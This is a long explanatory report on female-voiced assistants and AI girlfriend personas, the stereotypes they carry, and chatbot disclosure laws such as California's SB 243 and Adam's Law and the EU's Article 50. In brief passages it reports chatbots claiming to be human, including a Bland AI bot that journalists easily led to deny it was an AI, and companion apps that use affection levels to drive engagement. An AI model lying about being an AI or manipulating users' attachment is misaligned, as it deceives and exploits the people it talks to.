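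Character.AI holds private conversations, some of them with children, about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The 40 attorneys general asked for privacy protections in any sale of the company or its assets because a buyer might acquire those conversations.

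## Female voices and personas, from Siri to AI girlfriends

Millions of people were giving orders to software with a woman's voice years before Replika sold romantic companionship. Apple released Siri in 2011, followed by Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016. All four had only a female voice at launch. Together they held an estimated 92.4% of the US market for smartphone assistants, according to Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*.

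The companies gave these voices personalities too. A Google designer said the team imagined its Assistant as a young woman from Colorado who had a history degree and loved kayaking. Customers never heard most of this biography, but it helped the writers keep the Assistant's replies consistent.

### Coy answers to abuse

In 2017 the news site Quartz insulted and propositioned the four assistants to see how they would reply. When a tester called Siri a bitch, it answered, "I'd blush if I could". Alexa replied to the same insult with "Well, thanks for the feedback". Siri told users to stop only after they had made a sexual remark eight times in a row.

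Siri's line became the title of *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report UNESCO published with EQUALS, a coalition promoting women's digital skills. It argues that because assistants obey at once, however rudely people speak to them, each exchange with a female-voiced assistant slightly strengthens the association between women and obedience. Children who are still learning how to talk to others may be especially likely to pick up this association. A coy reply to an insult also implies that women tolerate abuse or even enjoy it.

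The report documents voice assistants' voices and replies well. Its claim about how they affect people's treatment of real women is a prediction based mainly on expert opinion. The report cites Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, who says that people's gender associations depend on how often they encounter them. That makes the prediction plausible, but nobody had tested it on users of voice assistants.

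It is also unclear how common abuse was. Robin Labs, which made an assistant for drivers, found that at least 5% of its interactions were sexually explicit. InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* repeats a much higher figure, that "up to 50%" of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. "Up to" usually describes the worst case, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

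### Whether customers wanted a female voice

The companies defended their use of female voices on commercial grounds. Amazon said its research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant, and both Amazon and Apple cited academic work showing that people prefer them. Customers who like a voice should use the device more and perhaps buy more through it.

The evidence that people generally prefer female voices was weak. UNESCO's report cites studies in which people preferred low-pitched masculine speech, or the voice of the opposite sex, or a male voice for authoritative statements and a female one for help. Apple made Siri male by default in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French, which is hard to reconcile with a universal preference for female voices. In a survey that Amanda Cercas Curry and colleagues published in 2020, most people said they preferred a voice without a recognisable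 gender. That isn't conclusive either, since people may give the answer they think is fair in a survey and then choose something else.

A preference that changes with the task looks a lot like a stereotype about who should do the task. The companies may have been right that a female assistant would sell better, and part of the reason may be, as critics argued, that people expect women to help them.

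### What the companies changed

The replies changed first. About 17,000 people signed a petition asking Apple and Amazon to make their assistants push back against harassment. By April 2019, Siri was answering the insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", and Alexa refused to answer some explicit questions. EQUALS said Siri's submissiveness hadn't changed. That seems too harsh, because the new reply was flat rather than flirtatious, though Siri still didn't tell the user that the remark was unacceptable.

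UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default, explore neutral voices and program assistants to discourage gendered insults (Daily Sabah, 2019). Apple followed the first recommendation in March 2021, when it announced that people would choose Siri's voice during device setup. Until then, Siri had been female by default in 17 of 21 languages. Amazon added a male-sounding voice for Alexa later that year but kept the female one as the default. InsideHook notes that voice assistants still often have feminine defaults. Chatbots with a voice mode, such as ChatGPT, generally let users choose from several voices.

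### "She" or "it"

By 2021 the companies were also denying that their assistants had a gender. Siri described itself as genderless, "like cacti and certain species of fish". Amazon was less consistent in its guidance for developers, writing that "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona".

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, checked these denials against what users wrote. They collected about 39,000 reviews and forum posts and used software to identify the pronouns that referred to each assistant. They also asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as whether it had children, and two annotators judged whether the replies claimed feelings or human activities.

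| Assistant | "She" or "her", share of pronouns | "It", share of pronouns | Replies judged humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 81% | 11% | 12% |
| Alexa | 70–77% | 20–27% | 22% |
| Google Assistant | 11–37% | 55–80% | 47% |

Google Assistant gave by far the most humanlike replies, yet people were less likely to call it "she" than Alexa or Siri, probably because it has a product's name and the other two have women's names. Little in the replies themselves was feminine. When researchers compared the assistants' vocabulary with lists of words associated with men and women, they found only tiny differences.

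Comparing three products can't isolate the effect of a name, because they also differ in voice, branding and customers. Still, the large gap between 81% and 11% suggests that design considerably influences whether people think of software as a woman. Siri avoided many of the personal questions, and Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that this is ethically safer but possibly less engaging, and so in tension with companies' wish for high engagement.

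### What experiments on gendered agents found

Clifford Nass, whose politeness experiments showed that people treat computers socially, also tested how people respond to male and female computer voices. In 1997 he, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green had 40 students learn from one computer and hear another evaluate its teaching. The words were the same whether the voices were male or female. Students found praise from a male voice more convincing, and thought a female-voiced tutor knew more about love and relationships and less about computers than a male-voiced one.

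Later research mostly fits this pattern. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) summarises earlier findings that people see masculine agents as more competent and feminine ones as warmer. In its own experiment, 40 people used an assistant that made mistakes and then either apologised or offered compensation, in a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice. Men preferred an apologetic feminine assistant to an apologetic masculine one. A company whose assistant often makes mistakes would therefore have a reason to have it apologise in a feminine voice.

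Female personas also tend to seem more human. Sylvie Borau and colleagues found this in online studies with more than 3,000 participants in 2021, and concluded that it helped explain why people preferred female bots. But people do not treat a persona better because it seems human. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) tested cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The 402 participants played with partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. They exploited female-labelled AI partners more than female-labelled humans, and trusted male-labelled AI partners less than male-labelled humans. The experiment used only labels, without a voice or a conversation, so even a small cue can change how people behave.

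*Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on flattering AI voices, found that participants rated the male-coded AI as warmer than the female-coded one, contrary to both the stereotype and Feuer's prediction. Men and women each felt more emotional trust in an AI of their own gender. If that result holds up, a single female default is not a good way to win everyone's trust.

Feuer also tested whether a flattering, female-coded chatbot strengthened gender stereotypes, and found no sign that it did. She argues that one short conversation is unlikely to have that effect, which is reasonable, since UNESCO was concerned about people giving assistants commands every day for years. Her result is still evidence against a quick or strong effect. Most experiments in this field measure how stereotypes affect people's view of an agent. Testing UNESCO's prediction would require assigning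 people a male or female assistant for months and then measuring how they judge and treat women.

A gendered agent may sometimes help. In *The Sound of Support*, Hwang and Won (2024) put voice agents into teams where one gender was in the minority, and concluded that an agent can offer some of the same benefits as a human teammate of one's own gender. However, men in the minority concentrated less on the task when the agent sounded male, although they talked more. The agents also did little for people who had experienced severe marginalisation.

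### OpenAI's Sky and the film *Her*

ChatGPT's voice mode launched in September 2023 with five voices, one of them a warm, slightly husky female voice called Sky. Sky attracted little controversy until May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a faster, more expressive voice mode for GPT-4o. The chatbot laughed, teased the presenters and, to many viewers, seemed to flirt with them. Sam Altman posted a single word, "her". In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

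A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her in 2023 to voice ChatGPT, telling her that her voice would comfort people. She had declined, and he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She found Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice and hired lawyers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but denied that it was an imitation, saying that another professional actress had recorded it in her natural voice. The Washington Post reported from casting records that OpenAI had hired that actress months before Altman first approached Johansson.

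Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, write that OpenAI launched voice chat by "apparently deepfaking" a famous actress. This overstates the evidence, because a deepfake would copy Johansson's own voice, and the casting records suggest that nobody copied it. Altman's approaches to Johansson and his post do suggest that OpenAI wanted people to think of the film.

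The dispute was mostly about consent, and a contract with Johansson would have settled it. A contract would not have addressed the older complaint about Siri, which is about giving a comforting woman's voice to a product that follows commands. *Her* was also a love story, which made it a strange model for a general-purpose assistant whose maker said it wasn't selling companionship.

### Ani and the girlfriend market

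In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its chatbot, Grok. The best known was Ani, an anime-style young blonde woman with a short black dress and a breathy voice. Users raised an affection level by talking to her, and at higher levels she became more sexually explicit and could appear in lingerie. Instructions reportedly taken from the app cast her as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user.

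The affection level encourages engagement by giving people a reason to continue that they can see on the screen. Three of the five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues audited also had relationship levels. Ani used the level with a character who had a woman's body, and rewarded time spent with sexual access. xAI soon added a male companion, Valentine, whom Musk compared to the brooding heroes of *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

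Appfigures found that 17% of the 337 companion apps active in July 2025 had "girlfriend" in their names, while 4% had "boyfriend" or "fantasy". Names are a rough guide to the gender of the personas on offer, since Replika and Character.AI have neutral names and offer partners of any gender.

AI boyfriends are stereotyped too. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) studied Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. His persona drew on the "bossy CEO", a domineering rich man familiar from Chinese romance fiction, and many of the tensions the study describes came from this role. When one woman told him about a vulnerable moment, he suggested she buy a virtual "teddy bear ice cream". Users also compared their chats online and found that he was telling many of them the same sweet things.

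### Stereotypes in companion voices and personas

The company ElevenLabs offers ready-made voices with names like "The midnight enchantress" and "The velvet rogue". Ross and colleagues played ten ElevenLabs voices, six of them sold as flirtatious, to 120 listeners in the United States and Canada. The listeners picked three adjectives from a list of 36 to describe each clip. The flirtatious voices read both the company's suggestive lines and a neutral passage of the kind speech clinicians use.

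| Text that the flirtatious voices read | Sexual adjectives, female voices | Sexual adjectives, male voices |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive lines | 57% | 46% |
| Neutral passage | 36% | 18% |

When the voices spoke neutral words, the male voices lost most of their sexual character, while the female voices kept much more of theirs. Listeners called two of the three male voices confident, serious and intense. The company's written prompts describe all three women as "breathy", and Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs carry a sexual meaning regardless of the words. Across all ten voices, listeners chose dominant and positive adjectives more often for the male voices and submissive and sexual adjectives more often for the female ones.

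There were only three flirtatious voices of each gender, so one unusual voice could shift these numbers a lot. Men attracted only to women used fewer negative adjectives for the flirtatious female voices than other listeners did. A man in another group wrote that one voice sounded like "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". A company that tested its voices only on likely buyers of an AI girlfriend would miss much of this dislike.

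Stereotypes also appear in the text language models write. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) compared companion personas of different genders, races, ages and incomes in three models. Female personas scored as less aggressive than male ones in all three, by about 12 points in GPT-5-nano, 7 in Qwen 3.5-9B and 3 in Ministral-14B. Age sometimes mattered more than gender. In GPT-5-nano, personas over 65 scored about 20 points lower for aggression than those in their early twenties.

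A low aggression score isn't a fault in itself for a girlfriend persona. But the models based temperament on gender, so a user who asks only for a woman may get a milder character than one who asks for a man. One of the models showed little difference between races but kept its stereotypes about gender and class. *Stereotypically Yours* suggests that the model's developers had targeted racial bias specifically. If so, they could probably do the same for gender.

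The obvious fear is that an AI girlfriend will also give way more easily than an AI boyfriend. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, tested this on five of Meta's Llama models, which they told to play a girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. They described abusive or controlling behaviour and asked whether it was abusive or controlling, which it always was. In some versions the user suggested the right answer and in others the wrong one. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how far the user can sway the model:

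sway = accuracy with a correct hint − accuracy with a wrong hint

relative sway = (sway with the persona − sway without it) / sway without it

Suppose a model without a persona is right 90% of the time after a correct hint and 70% of the time after a wrong one. Its sway is the difference, 20 points. If the same model scores 95% and 55% when playing a husband, its sway is 40 points. Its relative sway is then 1, which means the persona has doubled the user's influence.

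In the newer Llama 3 models, male personas were the most easily swayed about controlling behaviour and female personas the least. The researchers had expected the opposite. In the older Llama 2 models, adding a persona generally reduced the user's influence. Results were closer to the stereotype when the largest Llama 3 model had to name its emotion in response to abuse. The husband persona most often chose anger, while the girlfriend persona tended towards hurt and fear. With no persona, the model also chose anger most often.

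Grogan and colleagues' results show that developers can't predict a persona's biases from common stereotypes and have to test for them. But these models are old now, and the researchers usually ran each prompt only about three times. The results also don't show how a current girlfriend app would behave after months of conversation.

The worry about abuse extends from assistants to AI girlfriends. Replika users have posted accounts of berating theirs, in one case for hours whenever "she would try and speak up". Some researchers fear that such habits will carry over to human partners. As with UNESCO's prediction about assistants, that could be true, but we can't tell from these accounts whether using the chatbot made these users more abusive or only gave them a target.

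### What designers could do instead

By dropping the female default, companies can easily stop choosing a woman's voice for everyone. The effect on what people hear depends on which voices they choose, and Abercrombie and colleagues could find no figures on how many users had switched to a male voice. Random assignment, one of the proposed remedies listed in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022), would expose people to both female and male voices and still let them switch.

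User choice can also make gender more prominent. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) argues that if two agents differ only in voice, gender becomes the only basis for choosing between them. It proposes making the second agent a separate character with its own personality. But if designers make the female character warmer and more deferential, they build the stereotype into her personality.

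A deeper objection is that letting users choose a voice or persona reproduces existing demand. If most customers want a soothing woman, they will choose one, and the company can say that it only respected their wishes. The market for AI girlfriends is an extreme example. Choice is still better than a female default for an assistant that sets timers, because many people have no strong preference and will keep whatever voice the device comes with. Choice helps much less with companion apps, whose users want a particular kind of partner.

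A gender-neutral voice may not avoid the problem, because listeners may still hear it as male or female. In March 2019 a group led by a communications agency released Q, a recorded voice between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that listeners often can't place as male or female. Its makers tested it on more than 4,000 people. Selina Sutton's research found that people tend to assign a gender automatically to the voices of assistants. In Mooshammer and Etzrodt's (2022) *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, listeners rated an ambiguous voice as ambiguous on average, but individual ratings varied widely, and the topic it spoke about affected which gender they heard.

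That weakens the claim that Q is genderless, but the voice can still be useful. If some people hear a man and others a woman, users will no longer all learn to think of assistants as women.

Designers can also choose a persona that isn't human. Kai, a banking chatbot with no voice, answered personal questions by saying it was a bot and steering the customer back to banking. Another chatbot, Kip, appeared as a penguin because people don't automatically assign penguins a gender. But people tend to gender even agents that have only slight human cues, according to Seaborn and colleagues (2026). Jared Wong and Jin Kim found in 2023 that people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female, but that this could reverse when they saw it give emotional support. Removing the name and voice won't stop people from associating care with women, though the pronouns people use for Google Assistant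 suggest that doing so can still make a large difference.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest making assistants in servile roles male by default. This would at least break the link between women and service, but it would still give a human gender to tools that don't need one, such as timers. The BBC tried a male assistant, Beeb, but few others have.

Chatbots can respond firmly to abuse even while these questions remain unsettled. In a 2019 study by Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, people rated different replies to abuse, and polite refusals consistently scored well. Poncho, a weather chatbot in the form of a cat, went further and ended the conversation if a user who had sworn at it wouldn't apologise. A girlfriend persona that can object to cruelty and stop the conversation would answer the complaint about submissiveness more directly than a change of voice. However, a company may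 hesitate to rebuke paying customers, and a companion app has more to lose than a weather service.

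## The duty to say "I am an AI", from Google Duplex to California's chatbot law

On 8 May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience a recording of a phone call to a hair salon. A young woman's voice asked for an appointment for a client, said "um" and "mm-hmm" in the right places, and settled on a time. The voice belonged to Duplex, a Google program that makes bookings by phone, and the salon's employee gave no sign of realising it. The audience loved it, but critics called it deception. Within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, and the version it released later that year did. (Some of the callers really were human. Google told The New York Times in 2019 that call-centre staff began about a quarter of the calls.)

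Unlike someone who installs Replika, the salon employee had not chosen an AI product. She had only answered the phone, and had seen no app listing, terms of service or disclaimer. For people in that position, a notice at the start of the call is almost the only protection.

California passed a law on bots that September, but it would probably not have covered the call. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) says the law prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, with intent to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, which hardly describes a phone call. A companion chatbot that tells a lonely user it is human also seems to fall outside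 the law, unless it is trying to sell something or influence a vote.

### Why a seller may prefer silence

Companies can lose sales by disclosing that a caller is a chatbot. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia to receive a tightly scripted sales call from a human or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose its identity, it sold as well as the company's proficient staff and four times as well as its inexperienced staff. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by about 80%.

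Suppose a chatbot that doesn't disclose it is an AI sells to 20 of every 100 customers. An inexperienced employee would then sell to about five. Adding one sentence of disclosure would reduce the chatbot's sales to about four, eliminating its advantage over the inexperienced employee.

Customers who heard the announcement were curter and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The negative effect was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity late, and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now, so the effect may well have shrunk.

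In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that disclosure had a similar drawback outside sales. About 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled the others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people believed they were human. Players who thought they faced a bot didn't become more cooperative during the game, even when it kept cooperating. Hiding the bot's identity benefited both sides in this game, which makes it harder to treat every undisclosed bot as a fraud.

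Newer studies only partly agree. Nika Mozafari and colleagues reported in 2022 that disclosure reduced customers' trust, and so their loyalty, when the service mattered a lot to them. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more likely to stay, presumably because they expected less of a machine. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed more than 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, and labelling the arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure doesn't always lead to an 80% loss, but a sales department that has read Luo's paper would still want to know which case it is in before disclosing.

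### Whether people can tell without being told

Disclosure would matter less if people could easily recognise a chatbot. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested whether they could in 2025, using a version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each of their 284 participants had five-minute text conversations with a human and a chatbot at the same time, then decided which was which.

| System | Share of conversations in which participants picked it as the human |
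|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |

The persona was a shy young person who knew internet slang. When GPT-4.5 used it, participants judged the model to be the human far more often than they chose the actual human. Without it, they usually chose the actual human. The result depended on both the model's ability and the instruction to seem like a person, which a company chooses to give. Both models are old, and current ones would presumably do at least as well.

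Participants also knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, while the salon employee had no such warning. Voices are hardly easier to judge. In a 2025 study by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners took 58% of cloned voices for human, compared with 62% of real ones. A long phone call would give a machine more chances to make mistakes than these short recordings did, but booking a haircut doesn't take long.

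### What SB 243 requires

California returned to the subject with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company must give clear notice that a companion chatbot is artificial only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. An app that advertises itself as an AI companion may never meet that condition, in which case the company would not have to notify its adult customers. A character that insists it is human, as some on Character.AI did, might trigger the duty. The law doesn't specify when the notice must appear.

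California's chatbot law adds protections for children. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

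A child who matched the two-hour daily average that Character.AI once reported would never have seen the reminder, which appears after three hours. The law also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so a teenager who chats for two hours after school and two more in bed might count as having had two conversations, neither long enough to trigger the reminder.

All users must be able to see a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Companies also need a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made.

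The law names no agency to enforce the notices, but anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Trade groups led by TechNet objected that a glitch could expose a company to lawsuits over a single missed reminder. That fear seems exaggerated, because the person suing must have suffered an injury as a result. The $1,000 minimum makes small claims worth bringing, but it will often be difficult for a family to prove, for example, that a reminder in the third hour would have prevented the harm.

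### What the legislature took out

SB 243 began as a broader bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a floor analysis of the 3 July 2025 draft, describes provisions that are not in the law.

| Subject | Draft of 3 July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | Every conversation, for all users | No fixed time; only for known minors or where a reasonable person would be misled |
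| Reminder every three hours | All users | Known minors |
| Unpredictable rewards, and encouraging more use | Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Reports on suicide risk | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to crisis services, and its protocols |

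The Assembly's amendments to SB 243 were dated 4 September, about a week before the final votes. The Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) states that they "significantly narrow" the bill. Among other changes, the amendments exempted smart speakers and some video-game characters. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that had backed the bill, withdrew its support and called what remained little more than "value signaling".

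The rule on rewards and engagement addressed the commercial incentive most directly. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The Assembly committee gave unsolicited "I miss you" messages as an example. Under such a rule, it would have been hard to defend the curiosity hook that worked so well in the Harvard experiments, or a reward model trained to predict whether the user will reply.

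The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that the rule restricted speech. Courts would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the rule, comparing unpredictable rewards to techniques long used elsewhere online to encourage compulsive use.

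The wording was so broad that, read literally, it might have covered a language tutor that suggests practising tomorrow. A rule against discouraging users from leaving would have been narrower and easier to defend, but SB 243 includes no such compromise.

The rule disappeared with surprisingly little comment. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the analysis of the September version, describes the cuts to notices and audits but doesn't mention this one. The lost rule is not among the four main complaints in Tech Oversight's letter. The final Senate analysis still reprints the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument against the rule, a week after its removal. The record doesn't show who asked for the cut, so crediting either the free-speech argument or the trade groups would be a guess.

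### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which brought back a version of the rule for children. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before because he feared it could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors. *Companion chatbots* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) traces the law's framework to a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed and then halted. OpenAI also supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

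The bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) covers much more than disclosure. From July 2027, children will by default be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or framing a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. The chatbot must tell children that it is an AI and remind them periodically in long conversations.

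SB 243's duties to minors applied only when a company knew a user was a minor, so companies could avoid them by not finding out. Adam's Law requires companies to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Adults could therefore benefit from the rule about breaks if a company chooses not to check ages.

Enforcement also changes. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, while families can sue only over actual harm.

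Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but gives no date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January. If the deletion does too, the old reminder will lapse six months before the new one begins.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious in the circumstances to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. California requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead people. The European rule is therefore stricter in the many cases where a chatbot would not mislead people but is not obviously an AI either, such as a customer-service chat window signed "Emma".

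It also requires the notice no later than the first interaction, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. That rules out late disclosure, which reduced sales less than early disclosure in Luo's experiment. A Duplex call to a salon in Paris would have to begin by disclosing that a machine was calling.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. That date had looked uncertain because the EU was amending the Act to give companies more time, and the amendments entered into force only on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the main change as a delay for high-risk systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), the amendments postponed only certain duties under Article 50, and the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI was not one of them. A company that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million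 or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

What the rule requires of companion apps depends on what counts as obvious. In July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on the exception for obvious cases. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reads the Commission's approach as narrow, and TrustArc, which sells compliance software, notes that companies must give special consideration to children and people vulnerable because of age or disability. An app called "AI Girlfriend" can probably still argue that adults don't need to be told it is an AI. Even if that argument fails, one sentence on the first screen would satisfy the duty.

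### At the start, when asked, or repeatedly

Disclosure laws differ most in their timing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) compares the laws of several American states. New York's companion law requires a notice at the start and every three hours for all users, Utah's requires one before use and whenever the user asks, and Maine's sets no timing.

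A notice at the start works well for strangers, because the salon employee or loan customer doesn't know they're talking to an AI and can still hang up when told. The notice takes a few seconds. The company also loses any sales that depended on people thinking the AI was human, but it has a weak claim to those sales.

A duty to answer truthfully when asked helps people who missed the notice or have begun to doubt it. SB 243 contains no such duty. AB 410, a California bill from the same session, combined it with a notice at the start. Chatbots have failed to answer truthfully. The Assembly committee recounts that journalists at WIRED easily got a customer-service bot from the company Bland AI to claim to be human, even though it had instructions to disclose that it was an AI.

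Role-play complicates this duty, because a user who asks a fictional detective whether he is human may want the detective's answer. A chatbot can stay in character then and still say it is an AI when the question seems sincere. It will sometimes misjudge, but breaking the story unnecessarily does much less harm than lying to someone who wants to know. A duty to answer honestly protects only people who think to ask.

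Repeated reminders have a different purpose from the first notice. Someone who saw the notice at noon still knows at three o'clock that they are talking to an AI, so the reminder must be meant to interrupt them or to loosen an attachment. It is much less certain that it does either.

### Reminding people of what they know

The Assembly committee itself explained why disclosure might not address the bill's main concern. When trade groups argued that nobody mistakes ChatGPT for a person, the committee replied that the bill was "not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human" but about the psychological effects of intense relationships with chatbots. This was a good argument for the July draft, but after the September amendments, the provisions left for adults were mostly the suicide protocol and a notice for users who had been tricked.

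Most users of companion chatbots know they are talking to an AI, as Sewell Setzer reportedly did. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied Reddit posts by people who had become dependent on Replika and found users who felt responsible for the chatbot's needs even though they knew it was software.

Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have since argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders may do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so the reminder restates what they like about it. Others find it painful that the companion can never be with them, and stressing this when a lonely person is upset could deepen the distress.

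Experiments on labels suggest that disclosure can take away some comfort. In 2024 Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people, but that labelling a reply as AI-written weakened the effect. Matan Rubin and colleagues, in a series of studies with more than 6,000 participants, found that people rated the same AI-written reply as more empathetic when they thought a human had sent it. But these experiments compared people who held different beliefs about who had written a message. A Replika user who sees the hundredth reminder already knows they are talking to an AI, so both the loss of comfort and any benefit may be much smaller.

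There is still a reasonable case for reminders. Over a long relationship, users can lose sight of the fact that they are talking to an AI. The legislative analyses describe a Belgian man who died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza, and who had reportedly come to believe that it was a real person. A reminder may also help by interrupting the conversation, even if the user already knows what it says. Gamblers know that they are gambling, yet a 2021 review led by Bjørnar Bjørseth found that pop-up messages had moderate effects on their behaviour. A teenager in the third hour of a conversation might likewise go to bed because a message interrupted it, whatever the message said.

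SB 243's reminder has to tell minors that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. Someone who believes that their companion is a conscious AI, trapped on a server and in love with them, would already agree with that. A reminder that challenged their belief would have to say that there is no good reason to think the chatbot loves anyone, which is more contestable and more hurtful.

None of the legislature's analyses of SB 243 cites an experiment on whether reminders change how people use a companion chatbot. The companies could easily run one. A randomised test like Chai's retention tests could compare a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, a plain suggestion to take a break, and no message, provided the company also asked people how they felt.

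## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tell their chatbots about seeming human

The law mostly lets the company that trains a chatbot decide its manner with adults. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026, but its clearest statements about humanlike chatbots are in essays by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division.

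### Being conscious and seeming conscious

Joanne Jang led OpenAI's work on model behaviour when she published *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025), about six weeks after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. She distinguished whether a model is conscious, which she called ontological consciousness, from how conscious it seems to the person using it, which she called perceived consciousness. Jang thought nobody could settle the first question without clear, falsifiable tests. Researchers can study the second with ordinary social science methods, and she considered it more urgent because it directly affects users.

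Jang wrote that how conscious a chatbot seems depends heavily on choices developers make in the later stages of training about which examples to reinforce and what tone to prefer. She added that a model deliberately shaped to appear conscious might pass virtually any test for consciousness, and that OpenAI wouldn't want to release such a model.

She said the aim was for ChatGPT to be warm without seeming to have a self. It may use familiar words like "think" and "remember", apologise for a mistake, and answer "I'm doing well" when someone asks how it is. It should not have an invented biography, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, because these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion".

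Taken literally, "I'm doing well" is also a claim about an inner life. Jang defends it as small talk and says that constant reminders that a chatbot has no feelings get tiresome. That defence is right for most people, who don't take the phrase literally, but it is weaker for the few who do, whom the rule is meant to protect.

The Model Spec of the time called for the model to give an open answer when users asked directly whether it was conscious, and to acknowledge that consciousness has no agreed definition or test. Jang admitted that OpenAI's models often just replied "no".

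### Reliance, romance and engagement in the Model Spec

The October 2025 edition added guidance on users' ties to the real world. The model can support a lonely person, but it should not encourage them to withdraw from other people or rely on it emotionally. OpenAI later added principles for users under 18 that rule out immersive romantic role-play. The limit is looser for adults. Jang's essay excludes romantic interests from ChatGPT's default personality, but users can ask ChatGPT to change that personality.

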